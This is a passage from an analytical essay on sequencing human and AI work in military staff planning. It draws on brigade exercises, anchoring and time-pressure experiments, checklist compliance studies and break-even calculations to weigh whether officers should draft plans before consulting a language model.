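| **Headquarters' third** | **8 h** | **2 h** |
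| Mission analysis | 2 h 24 min | 36 min |
| Planners sketch alone | 15 min | 10 min |
| Staff builds its own COAs | 51 min (two COAs) | 8 min (one COA) |
| Staff opens the model's plan and settles differences | 30 min | 6 min |
| Wargame | 2 h | 25 min |
| Comparison and commander's decision | 30 min | 5 min |
| Writing, checking and issuing the order | 1 h 30 min | 30 min |
| **Left for subordinate units** | **16 h** | **4 h** |

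The staff spends 66 minutes of the longer timetable and 18 minutes of the shorter one drafting its own sketches and the COAs built from them. That is about 15% of planning time in both. An AI-first staff would save less than that, because it would still have to read and correct the model's plan.

If the staff did save all that time and used it for the wargame, the wargame would grow from two hours to just over three, or from 25 minutes to 43. Giving up that extra time is a serious drawback, because a longer wargame is more likely to expose a problem such as the missing bridging. But wargaming the double crossing for longer would probably not give anyone the idea of a feint.

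With six hours, the staff has time for only one COA of its own. The Army guide's planning techniques depend on having enough time for several, and in the guide's first step the commander decides whether to shorten the process. In six minutes with the model's plan, the staff can see whether it crosses somewhere else or reveals that their own plan cannot work, but they cannot develop it into a second COA.

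### Working time and waiting time

In a sealed run, an officer outside the planning team has the model write a plan and saves it unread. This takes the officer's time but need not delay the planners. Suppose the officer needs 20 minutes to collect the inputs and run the model, the planners need 18 minutes for their draft, and comparing the two plans takes 6. Done one after another, these steps take 44 minutes. If the run and the draft start together, the staff has both plans after 20 minutes and finishes after 26. If the officer starts during mission analysis, the run adds no delay, and the total is 24 minutes.

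The comparison is the only step that always makes planning take longer. A staff can shorten it by having the same officer put both plans on one short form as soon as the planners finish.

An early run may also go out of date. If division headquarters brings the attack forward by two hours, the saved plan will have the wrong timings, and the officer will have to run the model again. A small headquarters may struggle to spare an officer for this.

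### The smallest useful draft

Pitts describes an airborne battalion whose plan for seizing an airfield was little more than a route from the drop zones with a circle around the objective. In the review afterwards, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. Within 15 minutes they had a workable COA, much better than the original, which they had written weeks before the exercise. They had just fought the battle, so hindsight must have helped a lot. Still, the example shows that a staff that understands its problem can put a usable plan on paper quickly.

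For resisting an anchor, a draft has to commit the staff to choices that the model might make differently. Three sizes of draft would do this to different degrees:

- A sketch with a sentence of intent: arrows on a map and a line such as "Cross in the south at night while smoke in the north draws the enemy's attention." This takes a few minutes and records the site, the hour and the feint, but it does not show whether the plan is possible.
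- A list of decisive points, the places or moments where success matters most. Pitts wants staffs to work out how much combat power each point needs, how long it will take and which conditions must come first. The brigade might write: "First battalion across before the enemy's tanks react. Needs our only bridge, three hours and a farm track that can carry the vehicles." This brings out the numbers, but a northern and a southern crossing could have nearly the same list.
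- A full COA, with units, tasks and timings. This is the easiest draft to compare with the model's plan, and the staff can use it if the model is unavailable. It also takes the longest, and officers who have put an hour into a plan may defend it harder.

With six hours to plan, each planner probably needs to draft only a sketch and one line on bridging. With 24 hours, the staff can develop sketches into full courses of action.

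A sketch still cannot replace an order. Pitts watched a British battle group attack with an order that contained only the commander's intent. Its two tank companies did not support each other, and the enemy defeated them one after the other. After the comparison, the staff has to add the detail the sketch lacks, and a model can help.

Units can also prepare drafts before they have a mission. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* describes standard plays that a company keeps in its written procedures. When the commander names one, the platoon leaders already have an initial plan and know which rehearsals to run. A brigade could similarly keep a standard plan for river crossings. The staff would then have a human draft almost immediately, although officers could anchor on it too.

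### A brigade that talked its plan into an order

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division came close to human-first planning at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana in April 2026. Three captains from its staff describe the exercise for the Modern War Institute. The lead plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map. In the twelfth hour of planning for a defensive operation, the plans officer talked through the scheme for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed it, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

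Because the officers had settled the plan before the tool wrote anything, they could not anchor on a plan from the model. The transcript also recorded their thinking with little extra work, since someone has to explain the plan aloud anyway. But the tool only wrote up their plan, so they had no AI plan to compare it with. They used AI to challenge the plan in other ways. For example, the executive officer had it write questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

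Mission analysis was closer to AI-first. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and another produced a structured draft, which the operations officer took into the mission analysis briefing. The captains say people still had to validate the tasks and judge the assumptions. But if the tools missed a constraint and nobody noticed, the staff would have built its COAs by hand without accounting for it.

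The captains consider polished but wrong text the most dangerous problem they saw. The AI output included wrong unit designations, phase lines in the wrong order and plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes, which is a quarter to half of the headquarters' planning time in the six-hour timetable. The captains credit the section chiefs with catching these errors, but their account cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

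The brigade also had more time than the quick draft suggests. It produced three orders in about 23 hours each and says it kept to the one-third rule, which implies at least 69 hours from each mission's arrival to its start. Twenty minutes of talking and thirty of drafting would take 42% of a two-hour planning period. The six-hour timetable could still fit a shorter version. The lead planner would explain the COA aloud during the eight minutes for building it, and the tool would draft the order during the wargame and the commander's decision. That would leave half an hour to correct the draft and add any changes from the wargame.

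Colonel Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters that the time saved let the staff wargame for a little over four hours on average. In the transcript by Wright (2026), *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, Bell also said that the order for the defence was ready 72 hours early. Brigades there normally publish theirs at about the time the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance. These are participants' accounts with no comparison brigade, and they differ on some details. Bell says the brigade could send out a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains say within an hour.

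The tools ran on a connected, unclassified network, which a brigade at war may not have. The captains advise staffs to assume that the connection will fail and to rehearse planning without it. Staffs that draft first practice this regularly, and they already have a plan if the connection drops halfway through.

### Wargaming with a model

Staff-first drafting leaves less time for the wargame, but a model can also save time there. In the one-day wargame at the Command and General Staff College, students completed nine turns, averaging about 20 minutes each, according to the U.S. Army. At that pace, the six-hour timetable has room for one turn, which the brigade would spend on the crossing. The students had two hours of basic AI instruction beforehand, and a team had already built and tested the tool. A staff would have to do that preparation before the mission arrives.

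Another experiment at the college tested how best to describe a plan to the model. As Small Wars Journal reports, the staff wargamed two COAs with a model comparable to GPT-4.1 as referee. For the first COA, they described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured their own side, and people often had to step in. For the second, they ran two copies of the model side by side and gave one only the main effort and key tasks. That copy's results seemed far more realistic to the staff.

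The experimenters think too much detail constrained the model's reasoning. Alternatively, a long account of friendly actions, with little about the enemy's, may have made success look likely. In either case, a short description suits a hurried staff because it takes less time to write. The evidence is one comparison on one COA, and the only measure of realism was the staff's own judgement.

In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly force at 75% strength and cut the enemy to 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the model cited the full air and artillery support listed in the scenario. The planners realised that they had been assuming this support would have only a marginal effect. They reran the turn with weaker support:

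| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The experimenters say this proved the model's logic sound, but the reruns show only that its results changed sensibly with the inputs, not that 75% was the right figure. More usefully, the planners found an assumption they hadn't known they were making, because they already had their own idea of how the turn should go and the model's answer didn't fit it. A staff that had asked the model first might have accepted 75% without noticing the assumption.

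### Advice against the clock

Neither the brigade nor the college compared staffs that drafted first with staffs that saw the model's plan first. The experiments on time pressure tested online volunteers who answered short questions with AI advice, not military staffs.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. On eight of the 36 questions, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25. The trend was only just statistically significant. More time probably weakens an anchor, as long as people know enough to see what is wrong.

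*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the two orders of work. In the second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Half the participants saw timers, including one that suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle.

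| | AI first, no timer | AI first, timer | Answer first, no timer | Answer first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy score (maximum 1) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 | 79 | 55 |

With the timer, people who answered first followed the AI's poor advice 15 percentage points less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their accuracy was about the same. At these averages, someone who saw the AI's advice first would have scored about 22 points in 20 minutes, and someone who answered first about 17. That favours showing the AI's advice first when people make many small, similar decisions. But a brigade writes one plan, so a few extra minutes matter only because of the other work they displace, and one bad recommendation can matter a great deal.

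The effect of the timer was less clear in the first experiment, where 159 people worked both with and without it. Those who saw the AI first followed its poor advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it was removed. If officers do the same, a staff that trains only on rushed problems may keep skipping its own draft even when it has time to write one.

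If planning falls behind schedule, a staff should cut its drafting time before it cuts the comparison with the model's plan. Swaroop and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cao and others in which people always answered first. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. A staff that drafts first and then only glances at the model's plan will probably just keep its draft.

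### Saving the extra thinking for certain decisions

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Some of the 479 participants also saw the AI's confidence level (low or high). On questions where the AI was unsure and wrong, these participants were right 44% of the time, compared with 36–38% in the other groups with AI advice. People without AI were right 62% of the time on the same questions.

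Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without AI. Giving people extra time without the confidence label hardly helped, and it seemed to make them trust the AI's confident answers less. If a commander wants more thought on one part of a plan, it is therefore probably worth telling the officers why.

Later work has looked at other ways to use an AI's uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) defines *selective friction* as always showing the AI's prediction but putting a yellow flag on uncertain ones. This approach depends on the AI estimating its own uncertainty accurately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tried a rule that chose between the AI's answer and the person's based on how far the AI's top choice was ahead of its second. The rule gave the highest accuracy on one task, but the researchers applied it to answers they already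 had. They also warn that a model can be confidently wrong, in which case its uncertainty doesn't reveal the error.

Another option is to hide the AI's uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that doing so helped clinicians overall but made them miss more conditions. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An intelligence officer could make the same mistake if a model left out an enemy reserve because the reserve's location was uncertain.

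A language model's plan usually comes without a reliable confidence figure for each decision, so a staff would do better to choose which decisions to check by their consequences. In the six-hour timetable, the six minutes with the model's plan allow two minutes each for three decisions that are hard to reverse: where to cross, how to use the only bridge, and when to commit the first battalion. For each one, an officer should check the fact that matters most, even where the two plans agree, because both could rest on the same wrong count of bridging sets. The staff can correct the order of march or the radio schedule later, so those can go without a forced check.

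## How mandated independent judgement is received, skipped and enforced

A rule that officers must draft before they consult the model will probably weaken unless someone checks the drafts and uses them, and the paperwork may not show it. Hospitals in Ontario reported near-perfect use of a compulsory surgical checklist, yet deaths and complications hardly fell. Software can lock the model until a draft exists and log what changes afterwards, but an officer can avoid both by using a model on a personal phone.

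### Why the step comes to look wasted

Suppose the staff's own draft exposes a serious mistake in one of every 20 model plans, and the brigade writes ten plans a year. The chance that a year passes without a catch is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For an officer on a two-year posting, it is 36%. If a better model makes such a mistake only once in 50 plans, the two-year figure rises to 67%. Most officers would never see the rule catch a serious mistake, although one such mistake could still lead to the loss of a battalion.

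Planners would feel the effort of writing their own draft every time. Communications of the ACM describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, led by Louise David at Radboud University, in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. So a tired planner writes two lines instead of a page. If the commander already has a good plan and doesn't ask for the draft, the other planners also write two lines next time.

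A commander who suspects that this is happening needs to know which problem the staff has, because the remedies differ:

| Problem | What officers do | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Complain, but write real drafts | Drafts still differ from each other and from the model's plan |
| Habituation | Go through the step without taking it in | Answers hardly change from one mission to the next |
| Token compliance | Write just enough to satisfy the record | Every draft is on file, but none is detailed enough to contradict the model |
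| Open evasion | Consult a model first anyway | A "human" draft contains the same invented phase line as the model's plan |

Dislike of a step does little harm on its own, and the meal experiment suggested that it is a poor guide to whether the step works. Dislike may still be a reason to change the form or the deadline.

### Tuning out a warning in three weeks

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured how quickly people stop heeding a message they see every day. They asked students to install three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks, and to rank them. The apps came from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and recording sound at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on these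 four, and the instructions said that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with any of these permissions.

The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colours, symbols or animation refused 76%.

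The students still cared about the risk. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones. Some may have noticed that the forbidden apps never did any damage, and so ignored the warning partly by judgement as well as out of habit. But changing the warning's appearance had an effect even though it added no information about the danger, which suggests that lost attention was a large part of the problem.

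Habituation can start almost at once. An earlier brain-imaging study, which Schneier quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. However, Vance and colleagues found that responses partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

A brigade plans a river crossing far less often than a student installs an app, and each plan takes hours, so staff should become less habituated to writing the main draft than users do to pop-ups. Short questions that recur at every step are more prone to habituation. If each specialist must write down what the model's plan assumes about their field, the answers may soon become copies of last month's. The staff can vary the question, for example by asking the engineer one time how many bridging sets the plan needs and another time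 which single fact would make it fail.

### Full records and unchanged results

In 2009 the World Health Organization published striking results for a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to use during operations. Hospitals around the world adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital introduced one.

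| | Before checklist | After checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, WHO study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, WHO study | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a cut of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the halving reported in the WHO study. The hospitals' self-reported checklist use never fell below 98% after June 2010. Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

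Urbach and colleagues suggest that teams may not have followed the checklist properly, and they point to a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This doesn't prove that the checklist works when people use it, because teams probably skip it most when a patient is close to death. Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the pattern.

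Token compliance is only one possible explanation for Ontario's results. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than late adopters. The checklist may be less effective than the first studies suggested, since most of them compared results before and after its introduction without a control group. Other programmes with large effects had added team training, which Ontario did not require. The safest lesson for a staff is that a 98% completion rate is almost no evidence of whether the step does any good.

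Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) cites a 2015 study which found that many US Army leaders skipped the quarterly counselling sessions they were required to hold with their subordinates and made up the dates on the forms. A time-stamped draft is harder to fake afterwards than a date on a form, but staff could still meet the requirement by typing two cursory lines.

### Practical drift over northern Iraq

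On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The fighters were there to sweep the airspace for hostile aircraft. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that the day's tasking order lacked details of the helicopter flight, so the controller in the radar aircraft did not pass any to the pilots, who did not know that friendly helicopters were already there.

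Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior, explains the accident in *Friendly Fire* partly through "practical drift", the gradual separation of practice from written procedure. This can happen without anyone deciding to break a rule. A unit can adapt a procedure to its daily work for years without harm, until someone else relies on the written version.

Suppose the planners in the brigade have gradually begun to open the model during mission analysis, "just to summarise the order", and to write their drafts afterwards. They still do real work on the drafts, and nobody feels dishonest. But when the staff's plan and the model's plan both cross in the north, the commander treats them as two independent opinions, although they amount to little more than one.

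Waivers are a likely way for skipping to become routine. *Corporate AI as the Military’s Weakest Link* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, warns that temporary allowances for AI tools become standard practice, and that risk frameworks record this drift afterwards instead of preventing it. If division brings an attack forward by two hours, the commander may reasonably let the staff skip its own draft, but the waiver should expire with that operation. The commander could check how far practice has already drifted from the written procedure by asking an officer who joined last month how the staff plans.

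### Personal phones and unapproved tools

Many civilian employees evade rules on AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. This also happens in regulated industries. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, reports Australian evidence of elevated risk in those industries and lists preparing reports and supporting operational decisions among typical unapproved uses.

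Comparable figures for armed forces are lacking. Semper Admin Portal's *CamoGPT and Other Approved AI Tools*, an online guide for Marines, lists pasting controlled information into commercial AI among common errors, but gives no numbers. The use of unapproved messaging apps is better documented. After senators asked about the defense secretary's reported use of Signal, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven earlier investigations in its *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025). Senior leaders had issued repeated memorandums between 2016 and 2023, but Pentagon staff still used unapproved apps for official business. Some thought the apps looked secure. Others had turned to their own phones and laptops at the start of the pandemic because their organisations were not ready for remote work.

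By September 2025, the department had not closed 22 of the 48 recommendations from those investigations. The inspector general also asked for a department-wide assessment of how many people used such apps, but the responsible office agreed only to a smaller study and two survey questions. In Israel, where officers rely heavily on WhatsApp, a critic quoted in Globes' *IDF's WhatsApp addiction becomes a military liability* said, "We are world champions in not enforcing policy or regulation."

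These cases suggest that repeating a rule does little as long as the forbidden tool is more convenient than the approved one. The inspector general's first recommendation was therefore to provide approved tools that meet people's needs and are easy to use. The Pentagon has largely done this for language models. The Marine Corps message *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* opened GenAI.mil to all Marines using government equipment. DefenseScoop (2025) described a mixed reception and many questions in the first week or so, but *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026.

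An approved model gives officers less reason to use a private one, but it doesn't make them wait before using it. The Pentagon has put up posters urging staff to use the approved platform, so a brigade commander who tells planners to hold off for an hour is working against that message. The wait should therefore be short and the reason for it clear. An officer locked out for half a day has a much better excuse to use a private model on a phone than one who has to write a sketch first.

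### A precedent from fingerprint examiners

Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in forensic science, is much like human-first sequencing. A fingerprint examiner studies the crime-scene mark and records a judgement of it before seeing the suspect's print or other information that could bias the comparison. The examiner may revise the judgement later but must document the change.

The procedure is meant to counter an effect much like anchoring. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes research by the neuroscientist Itiel Dror in which fingerprint experts were more likely to declare a match after hearing that a witness had placed the suspect at the scene. The paper proposes extending the procedure to psychologists and psychiatrists who assess defendants. Their assessments resemble staff work more closely than fingerprint comparison does, because they involve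 many documents of uneven quality and many smaller judgements leading to a main one.

The precedent shows that experts can build such a rule into routine casework, but it is weaker evidence that the rule makes them more accurate. DiCiro and Sreenivasan cite a review of 22 studies of bias in forensic psychology, fewer than a third of which dealt with ways to reduce it.

Withholding information is also much easier in a laboratory. A colleague can hold back the file containing the suspect's print, and the examiner cannot produce another copy. A military staff can have an outsider keep the model's plan sealed, but any planner with access to a model can generate a similar plan in a minute.

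### Locks and logs

A lock opens the model only after an officer has submitted a time-stamped draft. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Army reimposed limits on AI usage in July 2026 after troops used up their allowances too quickly, so it can already control access centrally to some degree. The lock would need more than a usage cap, because the software has to identify which officer is working on which plan.

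A simple lock will open for any text, even "cross in north". The form could require a site, an hour, an order of units and the number of bridging sets. These details would take a few minutes to fill in honestly and nearly as long to fake. Officers can also bypass the lock by using the account of a colleague who has already submitted the form. The lock should be harder to bypass on a classified network, because copying the order into a phone would be a serious security breach as well as break a staff rule.

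The lock needs an emergency bypass and a named person who can approve its use. The Pentagon's messaging policy, by contrast, allowed exceptions but gave no mechanism for granting them, and the official responsible for the policy acknowledged confusion about who could approve one.

A log compares the staff's first draft with the final plan. If, across many operations, the final plan follows the model on every decision where the draft and the model's plan differed, the drafts are probably placeholders. If it never follows the model, the staff is wasting a second opinion. Drafts that hardly ever differ from the model's plan are the most suspicious, because a model may have written them.

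Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so somebody has to read the plans as well as the numbers. The log also loses its value once officers believe it affects their evaluations. They could keep a bad crossing site to look independent, or make trivial changes to look open-minded. A permanent record may also discourage the ideas the rule is meant to protect. Small Wars Journal advises officers to type nothing into GenAI.mil that they would not want to read in a newspaper, and a planner who follows that advice may leave out a half-formed idea for a feint.

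### Planted errors

In a spot check during an exercise, someone outside the planning team inserts a mistake into the model's plan, such as a second set of bridging, and sees whether the staff finds it. This tests whether officers still notice when the model is wrong, which the records cannot show. A staff that has already counted its bridges for its own draft should find the error quickly.

However, the sample is small, so a staff that finds all five planted errors in a year might still miss many others. If its true catch rate were only 55%, it would find all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). To rule out a catch rate below 86% with the same confidence, it would have to find 20 out of 20. A brigade could reach 20 only by pooling several exercises or by planting several errors in each plan, and the second option would make the model look far worse than it is and put everyone on guard.

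Planting errors doesn't keep people alert by itself, either. More than a third of the warnings in the app experiment were planted, and the students still let more and more of them through. The procedure had no step for telling them when they had let one through. A staff should be told the same day about every error it missed, while the officers still remember why the plan looked sound.

A planted error that nobody removes could end up in an order, so the check belongs in exercises, with a written list of the errors and one officer responsible for removing them.

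### A commander who asks for the first draft

The easiest check is for the commander to ask to see what the staff wrote before they opened the model. If the commander picked one of twelve planners' drafts at random for each plan, each officer would have a 58% chance of having to explain their draft at least once over ten plans (1 − (11/12)¹⁰). The commander could ask what the officer changed after seeing the model's plan, and why. An officer who wrote only a token draft, such as "cross in north", will struggle to answer.

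This fails when the commander is busy, moves to another post or sets a different example. According to Small Wars Journal, the top US Army officer in Korea told a conference that "Chat and I are really close lately" and encouraged subordinates to use the chatbot too. Officers who hear that may reasonably conclude that the commander cares more about using the model than about thinking first. Writing the question into the COA briefing agenda would at least keep it in use after a change of command.

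### Whether professionals will put up with it

Officers differ from online volunteers and may accept friction that consumers would reject. The expert quoted in Communications of the ACM expects this, but the article offers no data to support it.

Some experience suggests that professionals will follow a rule to judge first without software to enforce it. Forensic examiners work under a rule of this kind. The 101st Airborne Division's brigade drafted its courses of action by hand without being forced to by software, though its commander already distrusted models for that job. The Dutch surgical teams, the invented counselling dates and the Pentagon's messaging apps are counterexamples, all from professions where mistakes can kill. Even in a trial, with researchers watching, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to diagnose first deviated from the instructions.

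Expertise may also make people think the rule does not apply to them. DiCiro and Sreenivasan list several beliefs that lead experts to reject safeguards, including that experience protects them from bias and that willpower can control it. They also report that forensic experts tend to see bias in their colleagues but not in themselves. A colonel might therefore insist that captains write first drafts, yet read the model's plan without first drafting one of their own. If the rule covers the commander and the lead planner first, the others have less reason to treat it as a beginner's exercise.

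High stakes alone do not seem to be enough to make professionals accept extra work. They probably tolerate it best when they can see its use, as the 101st's officers could when their discussion at the map became the brigade's order. A staff could make its first draft similarly useful by briefing it to the commander as a separate COA beside the model's plan, which would give officers a reason to prepare it seriously.

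## Whether staffs should resist the model when its plans are better

A procedure that helps officers resist bad advice usually makes them resist some good advice too. As models improve, the procedure prevents fewer mistakes and leads officers to reject more good advice. In four comparisons from the experiments on cognitive forcing, answering before seeing the AI's advice, and unranked evidence, the countermeasure raised average accuracy only if the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time. A staff whose model is wrong less often can still have reason to use a countermeasure, if the mistakes it prevents would kill many more people than the rejection of good advice would. Whether current models plan better than a staff is uncertain, because there are few public comparisons and most date from 2025.

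### The break-even point

Suppose the model's advice is right with probability p. A countermeasure raises the share of correct decisions by g points when the advice is wrong, and lowers it by l points when the advice is right. On average, it helps only if

(1 − p) × g > p × l

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, so g was 19 points. The loss that cancels such a gain shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

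| AI is right | Loss that cancels a 19-point gain |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 2.1 points |
| 95% | 1.0 point |
| 98% | 0.4 points |

The actual loss can be calculated from the experiment's other figures. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and people chose the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without. On the questions the AI got right, people were therefore correct (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%, of the time with forcing and (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%, without. The loss was about 5 points, just under the 6.3 that would have cancelled the gain.

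This calculation is rough because the published percentages are rounded means from a statistical model, and both overall scores have standard errors of two points. The true loss could be close to zero or more than ten points. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the same calculation gives a gain of 6 points and a loss of 4.7, so at 75% accuracy forcing lowers the overall score by about two points.

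Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy above which a countermeasure does more harm than good, g / (g + l). Two other experiments allow the same calculation, the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues and the house-price study by Le and colleagues:

| Countermeasure | Gain when AI is wrong | Loss when AI is right | Helps only if AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing, ingredient choice | 19 | 5 | 79% |
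| Forcing, complete decision | 6 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Answering first, X-rays | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Evidence without a prediction, house prices | 21 at most | 7 | 75% at most |

An AI that is right nine times out of ten exceeds all four limits. These limits are approximate, and the gain and the loss would probably also change with the AI's accuracy, since a more accurate AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

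For a plan, the formula's result depends on whether one piece of advice means the whole plan or a single decision in it. If a plan has eight major decisions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all eight right in only about 66% of plans (0.95⁸). A staff should therefore apply the formula to single decisions.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following bad advice costs W and rejecting good advice costs R, the condition becomes

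(1 − p) × g × W > p × l × R

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the gain is 19 points and the loss is 5 points, W must be more than five times R.

In the decision matrix for the river, the southern crossing at nightfall had 60 expected casualties and the northern crossing at dawn had 150. Suppose this time the model proposes the southern crossing, and the staff sticks to a northern plan of its own. Rejecting the good advice adds 90 expected casualties. The countermeasure is then worthwhile only if following bad advice adds more than 450 on average. Stranding a battalion on the far bank without a bridge could add that many, but most planning mistakes would not.

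A staff can improve the trade-off by using a countermeasure only some of the time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people became more accurate when the system made them consider its advice closely only while their trust was high. A ten-second delay while their trust was low did not stop them from rejecting good advice. A commander can't monitor every officer's trust, but could order an extra check whenever no one objects to the model's plan.

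### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

If the model plans better than the staff, the staff might do best to leave the model's plan unchanged. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that idea in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g (unrelated to the gain g in the formula), which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

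| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it override good advice. If that is right, an engineer should be more willing to overrule the model on bridging than an artillery officer filling in as logistics planner should be to overrule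 it on logistics.

Planning includes both creating and choosing, since a staff creates courses of action (COAs) and the commander then chooses one. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks.

The analysis is now mainly of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems in it were classifiers, which sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no average loss or gain when they looked only at the more recent studies, from 2022–23.

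The loss reappears, however, in an update on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI, from a different company, checked another 30.

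Medical studies give less clear results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher on average than doctors who used it, whether they did so before or after making their own assessment.

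These averages do not mean that a staff should defer to the model. Researchers know whether the people or the model did better only after scoring the answers, but a brigade has to decide beforehand whether to trust its officers or the model. The experiments also needed tasks that someone could score.

Practice with feedback may narrow the gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 paper and found better combined results where people both learned the outcome of their decisions and saw the AI's explanations. Staffs seldom get that kind of feedback.

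### Machine plans against human plans

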